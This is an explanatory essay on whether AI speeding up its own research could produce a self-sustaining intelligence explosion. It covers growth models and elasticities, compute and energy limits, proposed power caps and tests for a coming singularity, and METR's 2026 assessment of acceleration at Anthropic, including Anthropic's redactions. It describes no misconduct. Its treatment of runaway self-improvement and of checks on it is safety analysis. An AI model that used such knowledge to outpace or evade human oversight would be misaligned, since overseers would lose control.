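One model uses elasticities to work out when AI progress would keep accelerating even if no people or computing power were added, which is called a self-sustaining acceleration. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. Better algorithms affect the speed of further algorithmic research in two ways. They change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they produce more capable AI, which does more of the research. The strength of the second path is the elasticity of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency,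 multiplied by the elasticity of research speed to AI capability. In the model, progress accelerates if the strengths of the two paths add up to more than 1.

In Jones's equation the direct path contributes 1 − β. If AI does all the research, the path through capability contributes λ, and the condition becomes 1 − β + λ > 1, which is again R above 1. When AI does less than all of it, R can be written as a product:

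R = λ/β × (rise in research effort per unit of capability) × (rise in capability per unit of efficiency)

Cunningham and colleagues used the shortcut to estimate λ/β. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have staff and computing power at the leading companies, which gives a ratio of 1. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. A model gains about 6.5 points when its training compute rises 2.7-fold, and they assumed that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute.

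On these figures, each extra point takes about 15% more efficiency. The loop sustains itself only if that point also makes research at least 15% more productive. To estimate how much a point raises productivity, the economists compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points more. They assumed AI gave no speed-up at the start of this period. By the end, Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. That is a gain of 9% per point, which is below the threshold and corresponds to an R of about 0.56.

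Cunningham and colleagues think that the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a survey of technical workers found speed-ups of only 1.4 to 2 times. On the other hand, one of the estimates they cite has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold each year instead of threefold. Putting the alternatives into their formula, with research inputs still tripling, changes R a great deal:

| Speed-up from AI | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency grows tenfold each year |
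|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.18 |

The most favourable combination is above the threshold, but it is probably too favourable. Research inputs may also have grown faster than the calculation assumes, which would lower λ/β. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. The same shortcut that gave a ratio of 1 here was wrong by a factor of almost three for chess.

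The 9% average may also hide a recent increase. If the first 8 of the 16 points had not sped up research and the last 8 had produced the whole fourfold speed-up, each of those later points would have been worth about 17%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect that the effect of each point is increasing. Their result suggests that the loop was too weak on average from early 2025 to mid-2026, but it can't show how strong it was at the end of that period.

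### Why the estimate could fall again

The effect of each point could also shrink. AI might speed up only some parts of the work, such as making code run faster, where a computer can check the result. Suppose training a model involves two processes with equal costs, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that process free, the total cost would only halve. R could be above 1 at first, while the improvable process accounted for half the cost, but it would fall as that share shrank. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt.

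METR saw a similar pattern in an experiment where AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents made cheap progress at first, but stopped improving much after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors, who cost about $2,500 for each 1% speed-up, kept finding improvements for longer. The agents' curve comes from one run on one problem, so it may not generalize to other kinds of research.

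A runaway could also stay narrow, with AI rapidly getting better at improving its own algorithms but not much better at jobs where success is hard to check. R would then be above 1 for research on algorithms while the effect on the economy remained small. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than an acceleration across all abilities, though they note that narrow research might lead to a method with much wider uses.

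Revenue from more capable AI also pays for chips and data, through the economic loops described earlier. The economists add the strength of these loops to that of the research loop, so if the research loop contributes 0.56, the others would have to contribute 0.44 to reach the threshold. Nobody knows whether they do, because the calculation needs five more elasticities and the economists give a figure for only one, the effect of training compute on capability. An acceleration that relied on these economic loops would probably be slower than one driven by software alone.

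In a note published by METR (2026), two of the economists describe their calculation as very loose and as a first draft. They think the most uncertain step is how much a more capable model speeds up algorithmic progress, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

To reduce this uncertainty, the paper suggests that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. Since that would be expensive, it also proposes asking research managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Companies could also publish how much they spend on running AI for their own research, a figure for which Cunningham and colleagues found no public data.

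## Compute, experiments and energy as limits

The estimates of λ/β treat research effort as a single quantity, but AI research needs both labour and computing power for experiments. More efficient software lets a company run more AI researchers on its existing chips, but researchers who cannot run experiments can only guess which of their ideas work. Whether the loop keeps amplifying depends on how far extra labour can make up for scarce compute.

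### How labour and compute combine

Economists often describe production from two inputs with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution. With equal weights on the inputs, it is

F = [½E^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (s − 1)/s

Here F is research effort, E is compute for experiments and L is research labour, each equal to 1 today. If wages rose by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs would use s% more compute per researcher, where s is the elasticity of substitution. Labour and compute are substitutes if s is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

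If s is one half, ρ is −1. With compute fixed at 1, the formula becomes

F = 2L/(1 + L)

Ten times as much labour raises research effort to 1.8 times its original level, and unlimited labour raises it only to twice that level. The same arithmetic applies to a company whose projects each take six months of thinking followed by six months of experiments. Unlimited AI labour could cut the thinking time to zero, but the experiments would still take six months, so the company would finish two projects a year instead of one.

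The table shows research effort at fixed compute for four elasticities.

| Labour | s = 0.5 | s = 0.83 | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 6.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 15 | 100 | 2,550 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 32 | no limit | no limit |

The ceiling also depends on the weights given to labour and experiments. With an elasticity of substitution of one half, unlimited labour would speed up the project tenfold if experiments made up only a tenth of it.

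The strength of the feedback depends on how much research effort rises when labour rises by 1%. With equal weights, effort rises by 0.5% at the start, whatever s is, so a loop with a λ/β of 1.5 starts with an R of 0.75. If s is 2, R passes 1 once labour has quadrupled, but if s is one half, R has fallen to 0.3 by then. A company that measured R only at the start could not tell which case it was in.

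Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this formula into Jones's equation and worked out when growth explodes on fixed compute. If s is above 1, growth explodes under the familiar condition that λ exceeds β. If s is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so dA/dt ends up proportional to A^(1−β). An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find (a negative β), which they consider fairly implausible. With a positive β, A grows without limit, but only as a power of time.

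In reality compute is growing, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If labour were abundant and s were below 1, the ceiling on research effort would rise at the same rate. If λ/β were also 1, software efficiency would eventually grow 3.3-fold a year too, roughly as fast as it does now. A shortage of compute could therefore keep software progress from accelerating without stopping it, as long as the stock of chips kept growing at that rate.

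### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure s. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each, they estimated the number of staff, the average wage, the price of compute and the amount used for research. If companies minimise costs, s is the slope of the line relating the logarithm of compute per employee to the logarithm of the wage divided by the price of compute.

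This gave an elasticity of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so labour and compute looked like strong substitutes. But the calculation treats a unit of compute as equally useful in every year. As leading models grow, researchers may need larger experiments to find out whether an idea works. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version, which replaced compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. The elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

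The results differ because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while near-frontier experiments became more expensive. Companies bought so much more compute that its share of their research spending rose, as happens when compute can replace labor. Experiments became more expensive because models grew faster than compute got cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as they would if labor could not replace them.

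The data cannot show which version is right. The weakest figure is research compute, which the companies do not publish. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. In the second version, this makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the estimate of how companies trade experiments against staff depends only on changes in headcount. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would do no harm if the true ratio were constant, but nobody has shown that it was.

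The first version is also less robust than its small standard error suggests. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold, though they describe the results as qualitatively similar. The change might matter little in practice for a long time, because with equal weights an elasticity of 0.89 allows research to go about 325 times as fast on fixed compute.

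In an online discussion of the paper, Whitfill suggested that the elasticity could fall as research expands, in which case a take-off could begin and then fizzle out. He also cited a report that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. If the company was minimising its costs, 1% more labour would have raised its research effort by about 0.4%, slightly less than if labour and compute had equal weights.

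### Smaller, cheaper and better-chosen experiments

The case for a tight bottleneck relies partly on economists' estimates of s in other industries. According to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), these estimates imply that unlimited labour could speed up research by between 2 and 100 times. Researchers at Epoch AI used a figure of 0.7 from US manufacturing, which Forethought translates into a maximum speed-up of about 6 times. But the estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and an intelligence explosion could change it by many orders of magnitude.

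One of Forethought's replies is that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. If a model of a given ability takes half as much compute to train, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. In the formula, E then grows in proportion to A, just as L does, so research effort does too, for any s. This returns R to λ/β and removes the bottleneck.

This works only if experiments on models of fixed ability remain informative. If the company uses its better algorithms to build more capable models, and has to test ideas on models nearly as capable, the efficiency gain cancels out, because the compute saved at a given level of ability is used up by experimenting on more capable models.

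Forethought points out that near-frontier experiments have become much scarcer over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute. Algorithmic progress does not seem to have slowed. This is good evidence against an elasticity near zero, at which progress would have fallen along with the number of experiments. It is weaker evidence against milder complementarity, because AI companies were also hiring quickly.

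Researchers might instead use small experiments to predict results at large scale, but this may have limits. According to one estimate collected by Cunningham and colleagues, pretraining algorithms have improved by a factor of 2.5 a year at frontier scale but only 1.5 a year at small scale. Some improvements therefore seem to show their full value only in large models, and a laboratory that ran only small tests could miss them.

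AI researchers might also design better experiments and stop failing ones early. In a survey cited by Forethought, eight AI researchers gave a median guess that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. That guess is incompatible with a model that uses equal weights and an elasticity of one half, in which even perfect researchers could only double the pace. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but unlike most estimates of the elasticity, they are about AI research.

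Forethought gives most weight to the argument that a company needs only one route to better AI that does not depend on compute-heavy experiments, such as improving a model's harness. It concludes that s is most likely between 0.83 and 1, so compute would probably not hold back an explosion until its late stages. That conclusion is about the speed of research, and the feedback would weaken sooner. At an elasticity of 0.83 with equal weights, a hundredfold increase in labour makes research six times as fast, but a further 1% of labour then speeds it up by less than 0.3%. If experiments still needed as much compute as before, a loop with a λ/β of 1.5 would have an R of only 0.43 after that hundredfold increase.

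Work from 2026 has not settled the matter. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. It cites central estimates of λ/β between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research, and concludes that diminishing returns would not prevent an explosion. Those values are high enough for an explosion if only labour matters or if experiments get cheaper as fast as labour does. But if experiments are held fixed, labour and experiments have equal weights, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, λ/β would have to exceed 2. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI takes over tasks from human researchers but deliberately leaves out compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 estimates inconclusive.

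### Limits on speed and limits on level

A shortage of experiments limits how fast A can rise. A different kind of limit applies to how high A can go. The standard example is the logistic equation, which biologists use for a population in a confined space:

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/M)

While A is far below the maximum M, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As A approaches M, the bracket shrinks to zero and growth stops, which gives the curve an S shape. The same bracket can also keep A finite in an equation where it would otherwise blow up, such as dA/dt = kA².

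The table compares three versions of that equation, all starting at A = 1 with k = 1 per year. One has no limit, one has a maximum level of 1,000, and one has a maximum speed of 100 units per year.

| Year | No limit | Maximum level | Maximum speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.8 | 10 |
| 1 | infinite | 184 | 20 |
| 1.1 | – | 1,000 | 30 |
| 2 | – | 1,000 | 120 |
| 20 | – | 1,000 | 1,920 |

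The maximum level barely affects the runaway until the end, when A takes about six days to climb from 10% to 99% of that level. The maximum speed ends the acceleration much earlier, when A is 10, but A then keeps rising indefinitely and overtakes the curve with the maximum level in year 11. A limit on speed gives people more time to respond, while a limit on level matters more for how powerful the AI eventually becomes. The minimum length of a round also limits speed, but it restricts how often gains arrive, not their size.

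Physical infrastructure can limit the level of capability, with the limit rising over time. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, hardware doesn't slow software research, but a capability can't be deployed until there is enough hardware to run it. He assumes that artificial superintelligence needs 100 times as much compute as artificial general intelligence and that capacity grows by 28% a year. In his run with a gain of 3, software takes 11.8 years to get from general intelligence to superintelligence. If capacity at the start of that period is eight times what general intelligence needs, hardware causes no delay. If it is only twice what general intelligence needs, hardware delays superintelligence by about four years. R is the same in both cases because the shortage affects deployment but not the research loop.

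The assumed growth in capacity is very slow by recent standards. At the recent rate of 3.3-fold a year, it would grow a hundredfold in less than four years, well before the software in this scenario needed it. The delay would return if shortages of power or money slowed construction.

### Landauer's bound

Thermodynamics sets a more fundamental limit on computing. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes an energy of at least k_B T ln 2, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this is

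1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

A site with a power supply of 1 gigawatt could therefore erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits a second.

Present hardware is far from this limit. Nvidia's H100, a chip that AI companies used in 2024, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and draws about 700 watts. If all the site's power went to such chips, they would perform about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations a second. The energy each operation uses could erase about 240 million bits at Landauer's minimum.

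An operation on 16-bit numbers needs to erase far fewer bits than that. If we assume it needs to erase about 1,000, chips could become 240,000 times as efficient before they reached the bound, which would take about 36 years at one doubling every two years. The bound also applies only to computing that erases information, so a reversible computer could in principle avoid most of this energy use. Landauer's principle rules out infinite computation on a finite power supply, but it allows enormous growth first.

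### When a power cap rules out a blow-up

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, try to turn physical caps into proofs that capability cannot become infinite in finite time. They calculate how many bits per second a site can process, given its power supply and Landauer's bound, its memory bandwidth and the bandwidth of its data connections. The lowest of these figures, multiplied by the capability gained per bit, gives a maximum rate φ. Progress then satisfies

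dA/dt ≤ Φ(A) × φ

The factor Φ(A) accounts for a more capable AI getting more out of the same processing. By their theorem, A cannot blow up if φ stays finite and the integral of 1/Φ(A) up to infinity diverges. The second condition is the general test for a blow-up applied to Φ.

The limit on growth depends mainly on this second condition. With a fixed power supply, A can grow at most exponentially if Φ(A) = A, but it can reach infinity in finite time if Φ(A) = A². Halving the power in the second case would only double the time this takes. The paper presents power caps as a safety measure with provable guarantees, but an operator would first have to prove that Φ grows slowly enough, which can't be done by measuring electricity use.

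A blow-up on a fixed power supply is still unphysical. A 1-gigawatt site could erase at most about 10³⁷ bits in a year, so a blow-up there within that time would require infinite capability from a finite amount of computation. A fixed limit on the capability gained per bit would exclude this. Jafari and colleagues define such a limit but multiply it by Φ(A), so the limit disappears if Φ is unbounded.

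They also recommend that companies test for a coming singularity by measuring the slope of log(dA/dt) against log A, which in a power law is p. They claim that this slope stays the same if we multiply the capability measure by a constant, add a constant to it, or apply any other rescaling that preserves order. Multiplying is indeed harmless. Adding a constant is not, as the equation dA/dt = kA² shows. If B = A + c, then

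dB/dt = k(B − c)²

and the slope measured on the new scale is 2B/(B − c), or 2(A + c)/A.

| A | Slope for A | Slope for A − 1 | Slope for A + 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 22 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| 10 | 2 | 1.8 | 4 |
| 100 | 2 | 1.98 | 2.2 |

All three scales describe the same AI and become infinite on the same date. The slope for A − 1 is relevant here because Jafari and colleagues set capability to zero on a reference date. If A is 1 on that date and k is 1 per year, A becomes infinite after a year, but the measured slope stays below 1 for the first six months. A company that relied on the test in those months would find no sign of a singularity.

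A further problem with the scale they recommend is that it has an upper limit. It measures how far an AI's average error on a set of benchmarks has fallen, on a logarithmic scale, towards the lowest possible error. If the error on the reference date is ten times that minimum, measured capability can rise by at most ln 10, or about 2.3. Because capability on this scale can never become infinite, a finite reading would not show that the AI's other abilities were under control.

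### How far software could improve

Software also has a limit on how efficient it can become, because any task must require some minimum amount of computation. How far away that limit is depends on the kind of software. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip. If a kernel already uses 50% of the chip's capacity, perfecting it can only double its speed. Other kinds of software have much more room to improve. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match the language model GPT-2 on its original measure of accuracy by a factor of 700.

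If returns worsen near the software ceiling, as Davidson and Houlden assume in their model for Forethought, the distance to that ceiling affects how long an explosion could last. Forethought's analysis of compute bottlenecks gives a tentative 10–40% chance that effective training compute grows at least 100,000-fold within a year with no extra hardware. Effective training compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. At the recent rate of threefold algorithmic improvement a year, a gain of that size would take about ten and a half years. It would require a software ceiling at least 100,000 times above the starting point, which is over 140 times the whole improvement since GPT-2.

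## What has been measured inside AI companies

Growth models can't determine how much AI speeds up research or how quickly research gets harder. The data that could be used to measure both are inside the companies, which until late 2026 mostly released figures they had chosen and calculated themselves. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal records and published its findings on 5 November 2026 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

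### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

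The team measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The newsletter thezvi quotes METR's broader conclusion that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

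METR had reasons to expect a smaller number. Research has diminishing returns and depends on growing compute, so a large acceleration would probably require some other input to grow very fast. Most of the METR staff who worked on the project accept the doubling, but *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's summary, mentions considerable disagreement within the team.

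### How firm the estimate is

The estimate depends on how METR analyses the scores. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's alternative methods give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make part of the later rise an artefact, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case 1.4 could understate its acceleration.

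The estimate also depends on models the public has never used. From released models alone, one could argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, and otherwise kept its old pace. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that this jump might be temporary. If Mythos was unusually large, progress could slow again once the compute used for new models returned to its trend.

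METR's data make this explanation less likely. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It also had scores for three unreleased models, which Anthropic finished training in July, August–September and September–October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9. But the series covers only a few models over a few months, and one company built all of them.

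It is also uncertain whether the acceleration extends beyond tasks with clear right answers. Epoch AI found faster progress across the industry on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. It found no acceleration on another benchmark, WeirdML V2, but had too little early data to be sure. METR lists AECI's focus on checkable tasks among the reasons its own estimate could be too high. Another reason is that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast.

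The estimate could also be too low. METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, and AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. Measurement is also getting harder, because many of Anthropic's benchmarks are close to their maximum scores. Two weeks after the assessment, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which evaluates public models and concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

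### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would have supplied 0.72 of the 0.9 increase. METR calls this judgement substantially uncertain and thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Ruling out training compute still leaves hiring, better data and a few good ideas as possible contributors.

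So far AI has mostly helped people work faster. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life" that suggest it could soon. Its effect on the pace of AI development could still be large, since a strong feedback loop does not require full autonomy.

Staff estimates of AI's effect on their productivity are much larger than the measured acceleration. The Indian Express reports that in informal polls and interviews, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. That was twice the gain staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

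Such numbers are hard to interpret. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives one strict interpretation of an earlier claim of a fourfold productivity gain. Under this interpretation, Anthropic would have to be indifferent between keeping its AI and having all its technical staff work four hours for every hour they work now, without AI and without tiring. The essay calls a gain of that size very unlikely.

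In a METR experiment in early 2025, experienced software developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). METR (2026) believes developers had become faster with AI by early 2026, but its attempt to measure the change produced only very weak evidence. It had cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

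In the survey of technical workers mentioned earlier, which METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported that AI made them three times as fast but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. Speed can rise more than value if people use AI to do extra tasks that matter less. Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. They expected 2.5 by March 2027, so they forecast a slower rise rather than a runaway.

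Anthropic's records of merged code are less subjective but need more interpretation. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output. In one simple formula, output = code^s × (other work)^(1 − s). If other work stays the same, eight times as much code doubles output when s is one third.

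Kwa's argument holds only if each line of code is as good and as concise as before. Other METR staff disagree with his conclusion, and Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Even a true twelvefold gain in labour could just double the pace. If labour and experiments have equal weights and compute is fixed, 12 times as much labour raises research effort only 1.85-fold with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and 3.5-fold with an elasticity of 1. Telling these cases apart would require knowing how experiments limited the work, which Anthropic kept private.

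### What Anthropic redacted

thezvi quotes METR's statement that it gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. It removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the information could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that this had happened and to describe, in general terms, what was missing.

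The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Outsiders can see the estimate of 1.9 but cannot repeat most of the analysis behind METR's conclusions. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so another team with the same documents might have reached a different conclusion.

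The redactions weaken METR's finding about bottlenecks the most. METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. This bears on the dispute over whether a shortage of experiments would stop an explosion. But METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more information, and it is not confident in its current view. Because of the redactions, readers cannot judge whether the latest change was right.

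Anthropic also withdrew a planned check on how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said revealing what drives the speed-up could give others a roadmap. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

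Publishing the evidence involves a trade-off, because a secret that makes one laboratory faster could also strengthen the self-improvement loop across the industry. But regulators could see the evidence without it being made public, and thezvi supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena it.

### Anthropic's own account

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The company had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models, according to Benzinga (2026).

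*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was closer to the threshold, at just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But the company also wrote that the overall acceleration might plausibly exceed a factor of two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

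METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The difference between 1.97 and 2 has no special importance in a growth model, but a doubling matters for the company's safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

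METR had also criticised Anthropic's evidence for its February report, which relied partly on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as negative. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but only because other evidence supported this. In September, the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, according to thezvi. METR's later estimate is compatible with that lower bound, so the two figures do not show a rise between September and November.

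### Measures of automation

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of the work AI does, not how fast the work goes. It rates each kind of AI development work from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. Claude "leads" 26% of the work, which means it operates at AL4, where it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. That share was below 1% in February 2026. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* also reports that AI is at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, and that Claude has not reached AL5 in any area.

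The share of work Claude does is not a direct measure of how much it speeds up research. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. In practice Claude also speeds up much of the other 74%. Its share could also rise without replacing any human work, if cheap AI labour led staff to assign many tasks that nobody would have done before. In August about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, far more than the number of people available to do those tasks.

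The index also cannot exceed 100%. It rose more than 26-fold in six months, from below 1% to 26%, but can now rise less than fourfold. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolates the figures to near-full automation by the end of 2027. If this happens, the index will stop rising when the strength of the loop matters most.

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which works on well-defined research tasks under human direction. Its next target is an AI researcher by March 2028. Both milestones concern what a system can do, and a company could reach them without progress accelerating if research became harder as quickly as the systems improved.

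Another approach is to count researchers' discoveries. In METR's *Notes*, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush used public records of discoveries in cyber security, mathematics and algorithms to look for an acceleration due to language models. These records don't saturate as benchmarks do, but they omit unpublished discoveries, which may include the ones that matter most for a company's next model.

### Acceleration and amplification

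A doubling of the pace could come from a runaway loop, a weaker loop that will settle down, or a single useful tool. The reproduction number R, which compares the strength of feedback with the rate at which research gets harder, is above 1 only in the first case.

Suppose software efficiency used to triple every year because staff and compute grew just fast enough to offset rising difficulty. Now suppose staff and compute keep growing at the same rate, each 1% improvement in efficiency makes further progress 0.5% slower, and gains feed back immediately. The table shows the new pace of progress relative to the old pace.

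| Year | One tool that doubles productivity | Loop with R = 0.5 | Loop with R = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 32 |

The tool doubles the pace at once, but faster progress uses up the easier discoveries sooner, so the pace drifts back to its old level. Efficiency still ends up four times as high as it would have been without the tool. With an R of 0.5, the pace keeps rising for years but levels off at twice the old one. In general, when R is below 1, the pace settles at 1/(1 − R) times its old level. With an R of 1.2, the pace in this simple model becomes infinite after 3.3 years.

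The runaway loop reaches a pace of 1.4 after six months on its way up, the tool after a year on its way down, and the loop with an R of 0.5 after about a year and a half. A single measurement of 1.4, however precise, therefore can't distinguish the three, and neither can one of 1.9.

METR compared one period with another, so it measured acceleration. To measure amplification, it would have to follow several rounds of the loop, which the three unreleased models could provide. For each model, METR would need the gain in efficiency, the effect on research speed, and the progress that the same effort would have produced without the new model. The self-reported jump from about sixfold to twelvefold covers only the effect on research speed, and not reliably.

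Progress apparently did not slow after the Mythos jump, and METR thinks AI's contribution has grown over time. Both findings fit a feedback loop better than a one-off gain from a new tool. METR also sees a significant risk of further acceleration, because it found neither clear bottlenecks nor strongly diminishing returns. This risk is a reason to take an R above 1 seriously, but an R of 0.5 would also make progress speed up for several years.

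### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

Before METR's assessment, the technology writer Ramez Naam had argued that current evidence points to a weak loop. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that R is between 0.1 and 0.2, so the feedback would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, let alone run away.

He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and expects very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies. But he argues that each step gets harder, so even maintaining the present pace takes exponentially more resources. Better AI may be one of the resources needed just to avoid slowing down. He also argues that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, and that progress showed no sign of runaway acceleration.

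Under Cunningham and colleagues' formula and main assumptions, R falls within Naam's range of 0.1 to 0.2 if the gain in capability from early 2025 to mid-2026 made research 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast. That speedup is close to the lower half of what technical workers reported in METR's survey, and far below what Anthropic's staff reported. Naam's range is therefore reasonable if one distrusts the staff reports.

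METR's assessment provides an independent check on R. A loop with an R between 0.1 and 0.2 would eventually raise the pace of progress by only 11% to 25%. The table below infers R from METR's estimates, assuming that AI caused 80% of the acceleration and that the pace has already settled. The last column also assumes that growth in training compute supplied half the earlier progress and has not changed. Algorithmic progress must then have sped up by more than the index as a whole, from 0.5 to 1.4 under the main estimate.

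| METR's estimate of the pace | R, all progress from research | R, half of earlier progress from compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest alternative) | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| 1.4 (all developers included) | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| 2.8 (top of the 95% interval) | 0.59 | 0.74 |

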